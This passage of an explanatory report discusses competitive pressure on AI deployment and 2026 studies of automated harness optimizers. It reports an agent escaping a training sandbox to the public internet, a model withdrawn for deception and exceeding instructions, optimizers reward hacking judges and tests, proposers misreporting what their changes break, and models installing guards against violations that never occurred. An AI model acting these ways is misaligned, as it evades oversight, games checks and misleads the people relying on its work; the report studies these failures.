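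The refusers' share falls faster if some of them copy the shippers. Suppose the gap is three points again, and each quarter one refuser in fifty adopts the shippers' rule. After 40 quarters, the refusers' share is about 10% instead of 25%. In this version, the careful group shrinks more because managers give in than because it grows slowly.

The refusers can also outgrow the shippers. If one shipper in ten releases something each quarter that is so harmful it loses half its business, the shippers as a group grow only 4.5% a quarter (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). If refusing winners prevents such failures, the refusers' share rises to 57% after 12 quarters and 72% after 40. When each failure halves a shipper's business, the two groups grow equally fast if about one shipper in eighteen fails each quarter.

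But managers may not notice when caution is the better policy. Suppose instead that 3% of shippers go out of business each quarter and the rest grow 10%. The shippers as a group then grow 6.7% a quarter, slightly less than the refusers' 7%, so caution is better on average. After 12 quarters, though, 69% of the original shippers are still in business, and each is about 39% larger than a typical refuser. A manager looking for successful companies to imitate would probably choose one of them. Alchian gives a similar warning, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with one player in each ahead purely by luck.

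The reversal also happens only when failures hurt the company. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's "natural check", it therefore does nothing about unnoticed harm, such as the harm from the retailer's refund line.

### Room to refuse

In Alchian's theory, a firm has to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. A retailer with few competitors or a popular brand can pay every refund it owes and stay in business for decades. Economists have disagreed about how important this point is. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's article for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of the view that firms maximize profit. If the mainstream reading is right, engineers can expect competition to eliminate any refusal that costs money, but if firms only need a profit to survive, many different ways of configuring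 an assistant can last.

How much slack a company has depends on its competitors. Alchian compares the economy to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. Similarly, a company can survive with little effort until a competitor tries harder. Slack also makes it possible for managers to pay refunds but gives them no reason to, and they could spend the money on a new office instead.

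Customers sometimes give a company a reason to refuse by paying for reliability. A bank that buys a support assistant can test it, demand the evaluation results and cancel the contract if it misbehaves. A company that refuses may then charge more or keep its clients longer, which narrows or reverses the growth gap. This works best when the buyer suffers from failures. A shopper choosing between two retailers sees the prices but can't easily see how each assistant would handle a refund claim eight months later. If the retailer bought its assistant from a software vendor, the vendor's customer is the retailer, which saves money when claims are dropped.

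Liability can make silent harm expensive. Suppose the average refund is $40 and one in a hundred customers wrongly discouraged from claiming a refund pursues the matter. Honest treatment is then cheaper for the retailer only if it expects a penalty of more than $4,000 in each of those cases. An ordinary small claim over a $40 refund won't lead to a penalty that large, but a regulator's fine or a class action might. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the law will keep pace, since AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt and companies have an interest in resisting rules that cost them money. Their doubt applies less to refunds than to new kinds of harm, because retailers already have a duty to pay refunds, even if AI gives them a new way to avoid it.

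Coordination, by contrast, changes the terms of competition for everyone. If a regulator required every support assistant to pass a refund test, no retailer would lose customers by adding one, and this source of the growth gap would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. A refund test is fairly cheap. Requiring a person to understand every harness change before release would cost far more, at least for companies that rely on automated search.

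### Companies that accepted a cost

OpenAI's response to an incident in September 2026 shows how one large developer behaved when safety and speed conflicted. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run reached the public internet when it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent reached a public chatbot through a gap it had found in the filtering of internet addresses. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls the gap a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools. It resumed training on October 1 after cutting off internet access for frontier model training, as the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*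 ("OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with stronger safeguards and no internet connection").

During the pause, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is closer to a company rejecting a model that competition would favor. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help. But the model did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

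So a leading company in a very competitive industry can turn down a more capable product. This is evidence against any version of the argument in which competition leaves firms no choice. It is weaker evidence against the two-group model, where the refusers fall behind because they give up some growth every quarter for years. In that model, a firm that lost 11 days of growth once and otherwise kept up with the shippers would fall from a 50% share to 49.7%.

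Conditions at the time also favored restraint. OpenAI had room to wait, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before it held back GPT-6.1. It had already notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, so it had good reason to expect that another failure would be damaging. Its competitors were under similar pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a wider industry push to slow development until safety measures caught up, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. We can't infer from a refusal under those conditions what the company would do if its safety record were clean and a competitor were gaining on it. In 2025, the same company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, then withdrew it within days.

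Jasper Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't make it. The argument from competition supports his view, because if safety depends on each developer's restraint, it depends most on the least restrained developer.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms for using its models is a different case because the pressure came from a customer. Demand for reliability doesn't explain the refusal well, and the company kept to its own limits despite the commercial risk. The refusal affected what Anthropic's models do, but its effect on the military's use of AI depends on whether another developer accepts the terms.

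All these decisions concerned whole models or major contracts. Executives made them, journalists covered them, and the companies could expect some public credit. Nobody outside the retailer will ever hear about a support prompt that an engineer declined to ship. The company gives up less by refusing the prompt but also gains less, and it makes many more small decisions like this than large ones.

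### The engineer's position

An executive's job gives her the authority to pause a training run, change the release rule, move the deadline and tell the sales team to wait. An engineer usually works under a rule somebody else made, such as the retailer's rule that the top-scoring prompt ships, and if she refuses to sign the release, a colleague can sign it instead.

The losses from a delay also fall on different people. When OpenAI delays a model, the company and its investors bear most of the loss. An engineer who holds up a release may get a poor review or miss a promotion, while the benefit goes to customers she will never meet. If her company judges its engineers by how far they raise the metric, she competes with her teammates much as the company competes with other firms.

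Staff can still influence what executives decide. Beaumont reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. The people who ran the alignment tests, or decided what those tests should cover, may well have influenced the outcome more than anyone at the final meeting. But their judgment counted because the company had set up the tests, and because Jain and the executives were willing to act on the results.

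Less than two weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an earlier incident.

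The public record doesn't settle who is right. On either account, the researchers didn't have the executives' freedom. OpenAI's leaders decided how much safety work the company would do and which of their employees' actions in the name of safety were acceptable. The three researchers wrote that they feared that how the company had talked about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, executives will hear about fewer of the problems that might persuade them to stop a release.

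## Experiments comparing automated search with hand-built prompts and harnesses

Engineers face much more competitive pressure if an optimizer can write a harness overnight that scores as well as theirs than if no software can match their work. During 2026, several research groups compared optimizers with hand-built harnesses, mostly on public benchmarks, and the optimizers usually scored a few percentage points higher. The experiments also show which parts of the configuration loop people kept for themselves, in some cases because the search failed without their input.

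### From prompts to whole harnesses

The early optimizers that Lee and colleagues describe worked mainly on prompts. OPRO, from 2023, shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and has it try to write a better one. DSPy, from the same year, lets a developer write a program as a chain of model calls. The MIPRO optimizer can then search for the instructions and worked examples for those calls.

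A score shows that a prompt did badly but not why. GEPA, which followed in 2025, also uses records of the attempts. A model reads a record, writes a short critique, and revises the prompt to fix the fault. GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from all the candidates that do best on at least one training task, rather than always taking the one with the best average. A prompt that handles one unusual kind of complaint well can therefore survive with a mediocre average. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) borrows this selection rule.

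Lee and colleagues thought this was still too little information for improving a whole harness. They estimated that GEPA works from at most 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) per candidate. That may be enough when a task consists of one prompt and one answer, but a choice in a harness can take effect many steps later. If the retailer's assistant has a memory that drops the order number after the second message, the assistant may not make a mistake until the ninth. A short critique of the ninth message probably won't mention the memory.

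### How Meta-Harness works

Their own system, Meta-Harness, came out in March 2026. It looks for the harness H that gives a fixed model the highest average score. Nobody can compute that average over every task the model will ever face, so the optimizer uses an estimate:

score(H) = [r(τ₁, x₁) + … + r(τₙ, xₙ)] / n

As before, r scores the record τ of the model's attempt at task x. The optimizer scores its candidates on the tasks x₁ to xₙ, called the *search set*. The *proposer* is the model inside the optimizer that writes the candidate changes, and it edits only the harness. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, as the proposer.

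The search works like this:

1. The researchers supply a few working harnesses. The system runs them on the search set and saves their code, scores and traces in folders. A trace is the full record of a run, including prompts, tool calls and answers.
2. The proposer looks through the folders, forms a view of what went wrong, and writes one or more new harnesses.
3. A quick check throws out candidates that don't run.
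4. The system scores the rest on the search set, saves the results in new folders, and returns to step 2.

A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. The proposer chooses which earlier harness to build on and whether to change one line or rewrite the whole program. In one run it opened a median of 82 files per iteration, of which about two fifths were code and two fifths were traces. When researchers want to optimize two things, such as accuracy and prompt length, the system keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Somebody then has to choose among the remaining candidates, which in one experiment ranged from 40.1% to 48.6% accuracy. The most accurate harness there gave the model more than eight times as much extra text as the one that added the least.

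Lee and colleagues tested whether the traces helped by removing them. When the proposer could read only code and scores, its best harness reached 41.3% on a search set of classification tasks. When they added model-written summaries, the best harness reached 38.7%. With the raw traces, the best harness reached 56.7%, and even the median candidate, at 50.0%, beat every harness from the two restricted versions.

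One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than an engineer could read before the next candidate arrives. An engineer who relies on summaries instead may miss the same details that the restricted proposer missed.

### Meta-Harness against hand-designed harnesses

The classification experiment tested GPT-OSS-120B on the criminal-charge task described earlier, on predicting diseases from symptoms, and on predicting the starting chemicals of a reaction from its product. On separate test tasks, the harness that the search selected averaged 48.6% accuracy. The best hand-designed harness, ACE, averaged 40.9% and used more than four times as much extra context. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where the selected harness scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. ACE did slightly better on chemistry, with 16% to the selected harness's 14%.

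ACE was not a very strong baseline here, since simply putting all the available examples in the prompt scored 40.8%. The lead over ACE shrank to 2.9 points on nine datasets not used in the search.

In the second experiment, the optimizer designed a way to look up similar solved problems before the model attempts a new one. Lee and colleagues tested it with five models on 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the average score rose from 34.1% to 38.8%. They had used only one of the five models to select the harness, but the other four improved too. A standard keyword search reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from looking up solved problems at all, rather than from the optimizer's method.

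The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands. With Claude Opus 4.6, the optimized harness solved 76.4% of them, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it started from. Another hand-built system, ForgeCode, had a reported score of 81.8%, which Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce from its public code. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the optimized harness had the highest reported score, 37.6% against 35.5% for the next best system, a lead of about two tasks. The optimizer had searched on the same 89 tasks that produced the final score. Lee and colleagues say this is standard practice on the benchmark, and they checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks. The result is still weaker evidence than the other two experiments, because a harness can fit a set of tasks without containing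 any of their answers.

### What it takes to understand a discovered change

The most useful addition to the TerminalBench-2 harness was a command that runs before the model's first turn. It lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory, and the harness adds this list to the prompt. The proposer logged a prediction with the change, that it would "reduce wasted exploration episodes" by three to five turns on tasks that depend on particular software.

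The log also records how the search got there, and a good engineer might have debugged the harness in much the same way. The first two candidates combined bug fixes with new instructions to clean up files, and the success rate fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third iteration, the proposer attributed both failures to the cleanup instructions, which had led the agent to delete things it still needed. It tried the bug fixes alone and recovered most of the loss. Three more changes to existing behavior also lowered the score. The seventh candidate only added information and left the existing behavior unchanged.

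To understand the snapshot, an engineer would first need to read about 80 lines of code, which is manageable. To check the hypothesis, she would need traces from before and after the change, because a higher success rate doesn't prove that the agent spent fewer turns exploring. Results for individual tasks would help too. The harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 tasks, which tended to need unusual software such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries.

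She would also need to know things about her company that aren't in any trace. On a company server, the folder listing might include customers' names, and the harness would send them to whoever hosts the model. The command times out after 15 seconds without reporting an error, so she would have to decide whether anyone should be told when it fails. If she worked through all this, she would have the understanding that the tracing condition requires, at least for this change.

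Other changes are harder to understand. The harness for olympiad problems sorts them into four subjects and looks up examples differently for each. For geometry, it takes the two closest matches without reranking them by difficulty, because the search kept selecting that option. Lee and colleagues report this but give no mathematical reason for it. An engineer could read every line of this harness and still be unable to predict when it would stop working.

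In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness with a newer proposer, Claude Opus 5, and found that a rule in the resulting classification harness stopped working when they moved the harness to new datasets. The harness chooses a prompt based on the number of possible labels and their average length. If there are 30 or more short labels, it uses a prompt that allows several answers. This suits criminal cases, in which a defendant can face several charges, but not Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions that each have exactly one correct category. For a customer who wanted a new card and mentioned living in the United States, the harness wrongly returned two categories. The rule is easy to find in the code, but a reader has to know both datasets to see the problem.

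An engineer also cannot rely on the proposer's own account of a change. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had a proposer predict which TerminalBench-2 tasks each round of edits would fix and which it might break. It predicted 51% of the fixes, compared with 11% for random guesses, but only 11% of the tasks that broke, compared with 5% for random guesses. At the retailer, a proposer might accurately log that the new prompt gives customers realistic expectations about refunds, without mentioning the customers who give up.

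The amount of code also matters. The main tool in Lin and colleagues' optimized harness had grown to 1,364 lines. When they added parts of that harness to the original one separately, the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points, while the memory, the tools and the code that monitors the agent each raised it. The useful changes in this experiment were mostly outside the prompt, which limits the optimists' point that people can read a prompt and delete a bad sentence.

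### Later comparisons

Lin and colleagues' full harness solved 77.0% of the TerminalBench-2 tasks after ten iterations and about 32 hours of search. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, solved 71.9% with the same model. Like Lee and colleagues, Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for both searching and scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that the search hadn't used, the optimized harness solved 75.6%, two more tasks than the bare harness it started from (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens.

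Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed their optimizer, *AutoSaddler*, to avoid this kind of overfitting. The optimizer repairs failures in a small batch of tasks. If a repair raises the score on that batch, the optimizer tests it on a separate development set. The final test tasks come from different groups again, such as software projects the optimizer has never worked on. AutoSaddler scored 9 to 10 points higher than the starting harness on each of three benchmarks. It solved 50.0% of 40 test tasks from TerminalBench-2, compared with 47.5% for the expert-tuned Terminus-KIRA.

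That gap is one task. But Terminus-KIRA's builders had refined it on this benchmark, according to Lee and colleagues, while AutoSaddler had never seen the 40 tasks. Even a draw would be a respectable result for the optimizer.

Park and colleagues also showed that automated search can make a harness worse. They removed the development set and the step in which the system reviews what each repair fixed and broke. On GAIA2, a simulated smartphone with everyday tasks, the score fell from 62.0% to 50.6%, below the 53.0% of the untouched hand-built harness. In one iteration, the optimizer added a new messaging tool and forced the agent to use it. Among development tasks that the original harness could solve, the failure rate rose from 8% to 22%.

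When Park and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on the same benchmarks, it barely beat the starting harness on GAIA2, beat it by 3.3 points on TerminalBench-2 and scored 2 points below it on a set of software repairs. Researchers may not tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Luck also matters, since each method got only one search in the main comparison. A second AutoSaddler search on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, compared with 62.0% in the first.

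*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. Its optimizer keeps candidate harnesses in a tree and sometimes returns to an older branch instead of refining the current leader. It had 15 attempts on each of six benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the frozen model. On separate test tasks, the optimized harnesses averaged 69.5%, compared with 64.8% for Codex, the best of four widely used hand-built agents. Codex also cost more than twice as much to run. When the researchers switched to the stronger GPT-5.4 on three of the benchmarks, the lead over the best hand-built agent fell to 2.7 points, and Codex did better than the optimized harness on the shopping tasks.

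| Comparison | Hand-built | Automated | Separate test tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, classification | 40.9% (ACE) | 48.6% | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, olympiad problems | 37.5% (keyword search) | 38.8% | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, TerminalBench-2, Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA), 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 76.4% | No |
| Lin and colleagues, TerminalBench-2 | 71.9% (Codex) | 77.0% | No |
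| Park and colleagues, TerminalBench-2 | 47.5% (Terminus-KIRA) | 50.0% | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues, six benchmarks | 64.8% (Codex) | 69.5% | Yes |

None of these experiments gave a human engineer the same practice tasks, the same budget and a few days to work. Codex is a general-purpose product, while HarnessFlow had about a hundred practice tasks from each benchmark to specialize on. The results therefore show that an optimizer can beat an off-the-shelf harness, but they are weaker evidence of how it would compare with a skilled engineer working on a company's own problem. Park and colleagues' comparison with Terminus-KIRA is the closest to that test, and the two nearly tied.

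### Cheaper models and models that edit their own harness

Many companies will find the potential cost savings more tempting. Yang and colleagues tested three small models, which cost far less than a leading one, on seven routine business jobs, such as auditing attendance records and approving budget requests. The small models did poorly with a generic harness. An optimizer then adapted the harness to each job and model, at a cost of up to $20 per search. This significantly improved 16 of the 21 combinations, and in seven of them the small model caught up with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leading model. The best small model's average rose from 31.4% to 80.2%, compared with 89.7% for Gemini, at 4% of Gemini's cost per request.

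On budget requests, the best small model went from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini. The optimizer wrote out the procedure step by step, hid the tools the job didn't need, and added a check that stops the model from sending anyone the same message twice. An experienced employee could have suggested all of these changes. But a search pays for itself after 13 requests on average, so a company has a reason to try it before paying for an engineer's time.

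The method worked best on repetitive jobs. When Yang and colleagues made the requests within a job more varied, accuracy with the optimized harness dropped from 89.1% to 68.0%. The method also helped the weakest model much less, which still scored zero on two of the seven jobs.

In these experiments a strong model writes the harness for a weak one, but in *Self-Harness* (June 2026) a frozen model proposes limited edits to its own harness, based on evidence from its own traces. The system accepts an edit only if performance doesn't get worse. The paper reports higher success rates in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), which compares such systems, adds that this works for capable coding agents, while small or specialized models need an outside optimizer.

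This further weakens the optimists' claim that a model with frozen weights can't learn from its work, because the model's experience changes the instructions and tools it uses later. People still decide which parts of the harness the model may edit and what counts as getting worse.

### Automating the judge and the optimizer

Those last decisions are part of evaluation, and researchers have begun to automate parts of that too. Many companies use a language model as a judge to grade another model's work. *SPEAR*, a paper by Lu, Feng and colleagues at LinkedIn (2026), describes an optimizer that rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge's grades agree with human ones. The optimizer can write and run programs to look for patterns in the judge's mistakes.

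One LinkedIn judge checks whether a hiring assistant has correctly recorded a job's location. Lu and colleagues measured its agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The original prompt scored 0.035. The optimizer SPEAR averaged 0.483 over seven runs, and another optimizer, GEPA, averaged 0.260. The experiment doesn't show whether SPEAR would beat an expert who set out to write a good judge prompt, because Lu and colleagues compared it only with the original prompts and other optimizers.

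In one run, SPEAR found records that human graders had marked as correct even though they required a candidate to live within commuting distance of "US/EMEA", a region that covers several continents. SPEAR then wrote a new prompt instructing the judge to rely only on locations the recruiter had stated and to fail impossible commuting requirements. These rules are sensible, but adding them changed what counts as a correct record, and a team that looked only at the improved kappa wouldn't know that SPEAR had done so.

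SPEAR can also fit its practice data too closely. For a judge of employment type, one SPEAR prompt scored 0.820 on one half of a dataset and 0.377 on the other, where GEPA's prompt scored 0.691. SPEAR's standard of correctness still comes from people, since three annotators graded the hiring records and an expert settled their disagreements. If a company then uses the tuned judge to score candidates for another optimizer, those grades may be the main human judgment in the process.

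In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and two colleagues (2026) propose adding a second loop to automated harness search. The inner loop improves a harness for one task, much as Meta-Harness does. The outer loop improves the inner loop, including the proposer's and evaluator's instructions, the scoring function and the stopping rule. The four researchers work at Sylph.AI, which plans to sell a product based on the idea. They describe the algorithm but report no experiments.

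In Seong and colleagues' design, the outer loop favors whichever inner loop produces the highest final scores, but it can also change the evaluator that gives those scores. A more lenient evaluator would raise the scores without improving any harness. To prevent this, someone must keep at least one standard that the outer loop cannot change. People supply the tasks, each with a checklist of success criteria, but the outer loop can change how strictly the evaluator applies the checklist.

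### What people still supplied

Apart from that untested proposal, the researchers made a similar set of decisions before each search began:

- They chose the objective and the rule for scoring it. Yang and colleagues, for example, picked jobs whose results a program could check.
- They chose the search set. Lee and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 tasks that a simple harness finds difficult, because an optimizer learns little from tasks it already passes.
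- They supplied starting harnesses. Lee and colleagues began with good hand-built ones, so their optimizer inherited a lot of human work. Lin and colleagues began with a single tool for running commands, to make it clear which gains came from the search.
- They set prohibitions. Lin and colleagues' proposer can't edit the program that checks answers, switch to another model or raise the model's reasoning budget. Without such limits, an optimizer could raise its score by tampering with the test.
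- They wrote the proposer's instructions.

Lee and colleagues call the quality of these instructions "the strongest lever" on whether the search works. In their experience, rewriting the instructions mattered more than running more iterations or trying more candidates. They suggest running a few short trial searches just to improve the instructions. They recommend stating the objective, the files to produce and what the proposer must not do, but not how to diagnose failures. They base this advice on building one such system, and they didn't measure the effect.

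Park and colleagues gave their proposer a list of the kinds of change it could make and told it to start with changes to code. Without this guidance, 91.5% of its edits were changes to wording, and the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 56.9%. Lu and colleagues gave a general coding agent the same model, tools and budget as SPEAR, but replaced their detailed instructions with a short generic prompt and removed the safeguards. Its kappa on job locations was 0.183, compared with 0.444 for SPEAR in matched runs. However, Yang and colleagues found that handwritten advice about which fix suits which failure didn't reliably help.

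In several of these experiments, a person with different judgment would have produced a different harness without writing any of its code, by changing the objective, the practice tasks or the limits on the search. The retailer's engineer has the same kind of influence when she adds her refund test to the search set.

The researchers who made these choices had designed the optimizers and spent months on them. A company that downloads an optimizer gets their instructions and prohibitions as defaults, and its own engineer may choose only the metric and the tasks.

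### Clear scores and the limits of a frozen model

All these optimizers need a score. Hong and colleagues state that theirs applies only to tasks with an automatic grader, and Yang and colleagues note that the jobs in their study had clearer measures of success and tidier data than real workplaces do. A program can check part of a support assistant's work, such as whether a refund arrived, but whether the assistant treated an angry customer fairly is much harder to score. An optimizer can still use a number that stands in for fairness, but this carries the same risk as the retailer's resolution rate.

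Researchers also disagree about what a better harness adds. It might only help a model do reliably what it could already do some of the time, which Kim and colleagues call *elicitation*. Or it might let the model solve tasks that were previously out of reach, which they call *expansion*. They tell the two apart by giving the model many attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

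1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a new harness raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 5% to 60%, a gain of 55 points. Over 64 attempts, the old harness would already have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, so the new one could add at most 4 points. A harness that expands what the model can do should keep its advantage even after many attempts.

On the criminal-charge cases, most of the gain came from drawing out ability the model already had. The optimized harness raised accuracy on a single attempt by 25 points, and 21 of these came from cases that the small model had also solved at least once in 64 attempts with the original harness. Over 64 attempts, the model solved 53 of 100 cases with the original harness and 56 with the optimized one, which added seven cases and lost four. A larger model with the original harness scored 16 points lower than the small model with the optimized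 harness on a single attempt, but 4 points higher over 64 attempts.

Kim and colleagues found that optimizing the harness somewhat expanded the range of questions the model could solve when it could look things up. On a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and failed to find the right page in all 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions in that dataset, the share that the small model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 70.7% to 73.2% at most, while a larger model reached 78.0%. A new automated search that concentrated on hard questions helped the model solve them more often, but didn't increase the number it could solve.

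*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) raises the related concern that some of an optimizer's apparent improvement may come from repeated attempts, which use a lot of computation, rather than from a harness that will work on new tasks. The paper proposes giving the same amount of computation to simpler methods, such as trying a task many times or revising one answer repeatedly, and comparing the results.

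The difference between elicitation and expansion may not matter much to a retailer, because a customer usually gets one answer and wants it to be right. It matters more to anyone who tests a frozen model and assumes the results will hold. The best small model in Yang and colleagues' experiment went from 31.4% to 80.2% without any change to its weights. Anyone who had tested it only with the generic harness would have badly underestimated what it could do.

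## Experiments on what optimizers do when the metric is wrong

An optimizer given a rough proxy for what people want, such as the retailer's resolution rate, may *reward hack*, which means raising the metric without achieving what people wanted it to measure. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to keep options that score well only because of flaws in the metric.

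### Why choosing the top scorer favors errors

Suppose an optimizer produces 50 candidate prompts. Each has a true quality that nobody can see, and the metric measures it with some error:

score = true quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random candidate's error is as likely to lower its score as to raise it, but the top scorer out of 50 usually has both high quality and a lucky error. The score is the sum of quality and error, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 3.2. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the winner's expected true quality is only about 1.6.

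The winner is still the best choice if the scores are all we have. But a manager who takes 3.2 as the size of the improvement overestimates it by a factor of two.

Now suppose a person rates the winner without seeing its score. This rating is as noisy as the metric, but its errors are independent of the metric's. It comes back as 0, which is average. The best estimate gives equal weight to the score, the rating and the starting expectation of 0:

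expected quality = (3.2 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 1.1

The runner-up scores about 2.6 on average, so its expected quality is 1.3. The winner has lost its lead, even though the rater was no more accurate than the metric. With typical scores, any rating below about 0.75 puts the runner-up ahead, which happens roughly one time in four. The rater can therefore change the outcome if their opinion counts, but not if the top scorer ships regardless. In 2025, OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite testers' warnings.

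The reviewer's rating is informative because its errors are independent of the metric's. A reviewer who looks at the score first, or who is impressed by the surface features that raise it, will tend to repeat the metric's mistakes.

As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a metric that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Problems arise when the error differs between candidates, especially if it is rare and large. Suppose one candidate in a hundred contains a trick that lifts its score far above that of any candidate without it. The chance that at least one candidate has the trick is about 40% with 50 candidates and 95% with 300. A longer search is therefore more likely to find both an excellent prompt and the trick.

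### Higher scores without better work

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on what went wrong when one model rewrote the prompts and another graded the results. Wahi had run prompt optimizers on systems that review contracts and computer code.

In one case, the system had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and the judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer had the system wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at identifying bad clauses.

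Another optimizer was supposed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Human ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's many 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The system promoted the placeholder prompt as its best candidate, and only a human audit caught the problem.

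An optimizer can also do damage without finding a loophole. In one case, a data-loading bug had labeled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly pointed out the missing clauses, but the metric counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the system's output match the wrong label.

Wahi's report shows that such failures happen in working systems, but not how common they are. It is one engineer's account, based mostly on small test sets, each run only once, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are internal.

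*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in a more controlled setting, optimizing harnesses for an agent that fills in missing code in real software projects. A solution succeeds only if it passes the project's tests and withstands a known attack. In one version of the experiment, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the system accepted any change that didn't lower the share of tasks with working code. On the 30 tasks in the search set, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 46.7% with the starting harness to 100%.

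Yu and colleagues inspected the records of these runs and found that the code was not secure. The optimizer hadn't tampered with the grader, because the system restored the scoring files before every evaluation. The security score also came from running real attacks, not from a judge that could be fooled. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks the proposer was working to pass.

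Every optimizer the researchers tested had a milder version of this problem. The researchers measured how much each one improved security on the search set, then on 30 other tasks with kinds of bug it hadn't encountered. One task is worth about 3.3 points, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Optimizer and objective | Security gain on the search set | Security gain on unfamiliar bugs |
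|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, working code only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both merged into one score | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness, both kept separate | +36.6 | +20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that improves coding agents, gained 20 points on the search set, but none of that gain carried over to tasks outside it. Several of its harnesses treated every task as if it contained the kind of bug most common in the search set. Even Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues' own system, kept only 55% of its gain. Anyone who approved one of these harnesses based on its search score would have expected far more security than it provided.

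### Repairs for failures that never happened

An optimizer can also misjudge what needs fixing when the metric is right. In *Phantom Guardrails* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues showed models the records of a simple board game, with every move labeled legal or illegal. The models could install any of four guards around the player. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule", but in most of the experiments no such violation occurred.

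When the records contained a real violation, all five models installed the guard in all 60 runs. When the records contained only legal moves and no noticeable pattern, the models installed it in none of the 60 runs. Wang and colleagues then used games that were also legal but in which a player sometimes moved to the same square twice. The models installed the guard in 15 of these 60 runs and justified it by citing violations that hadn't happened. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15, and two of the five models never installed it.

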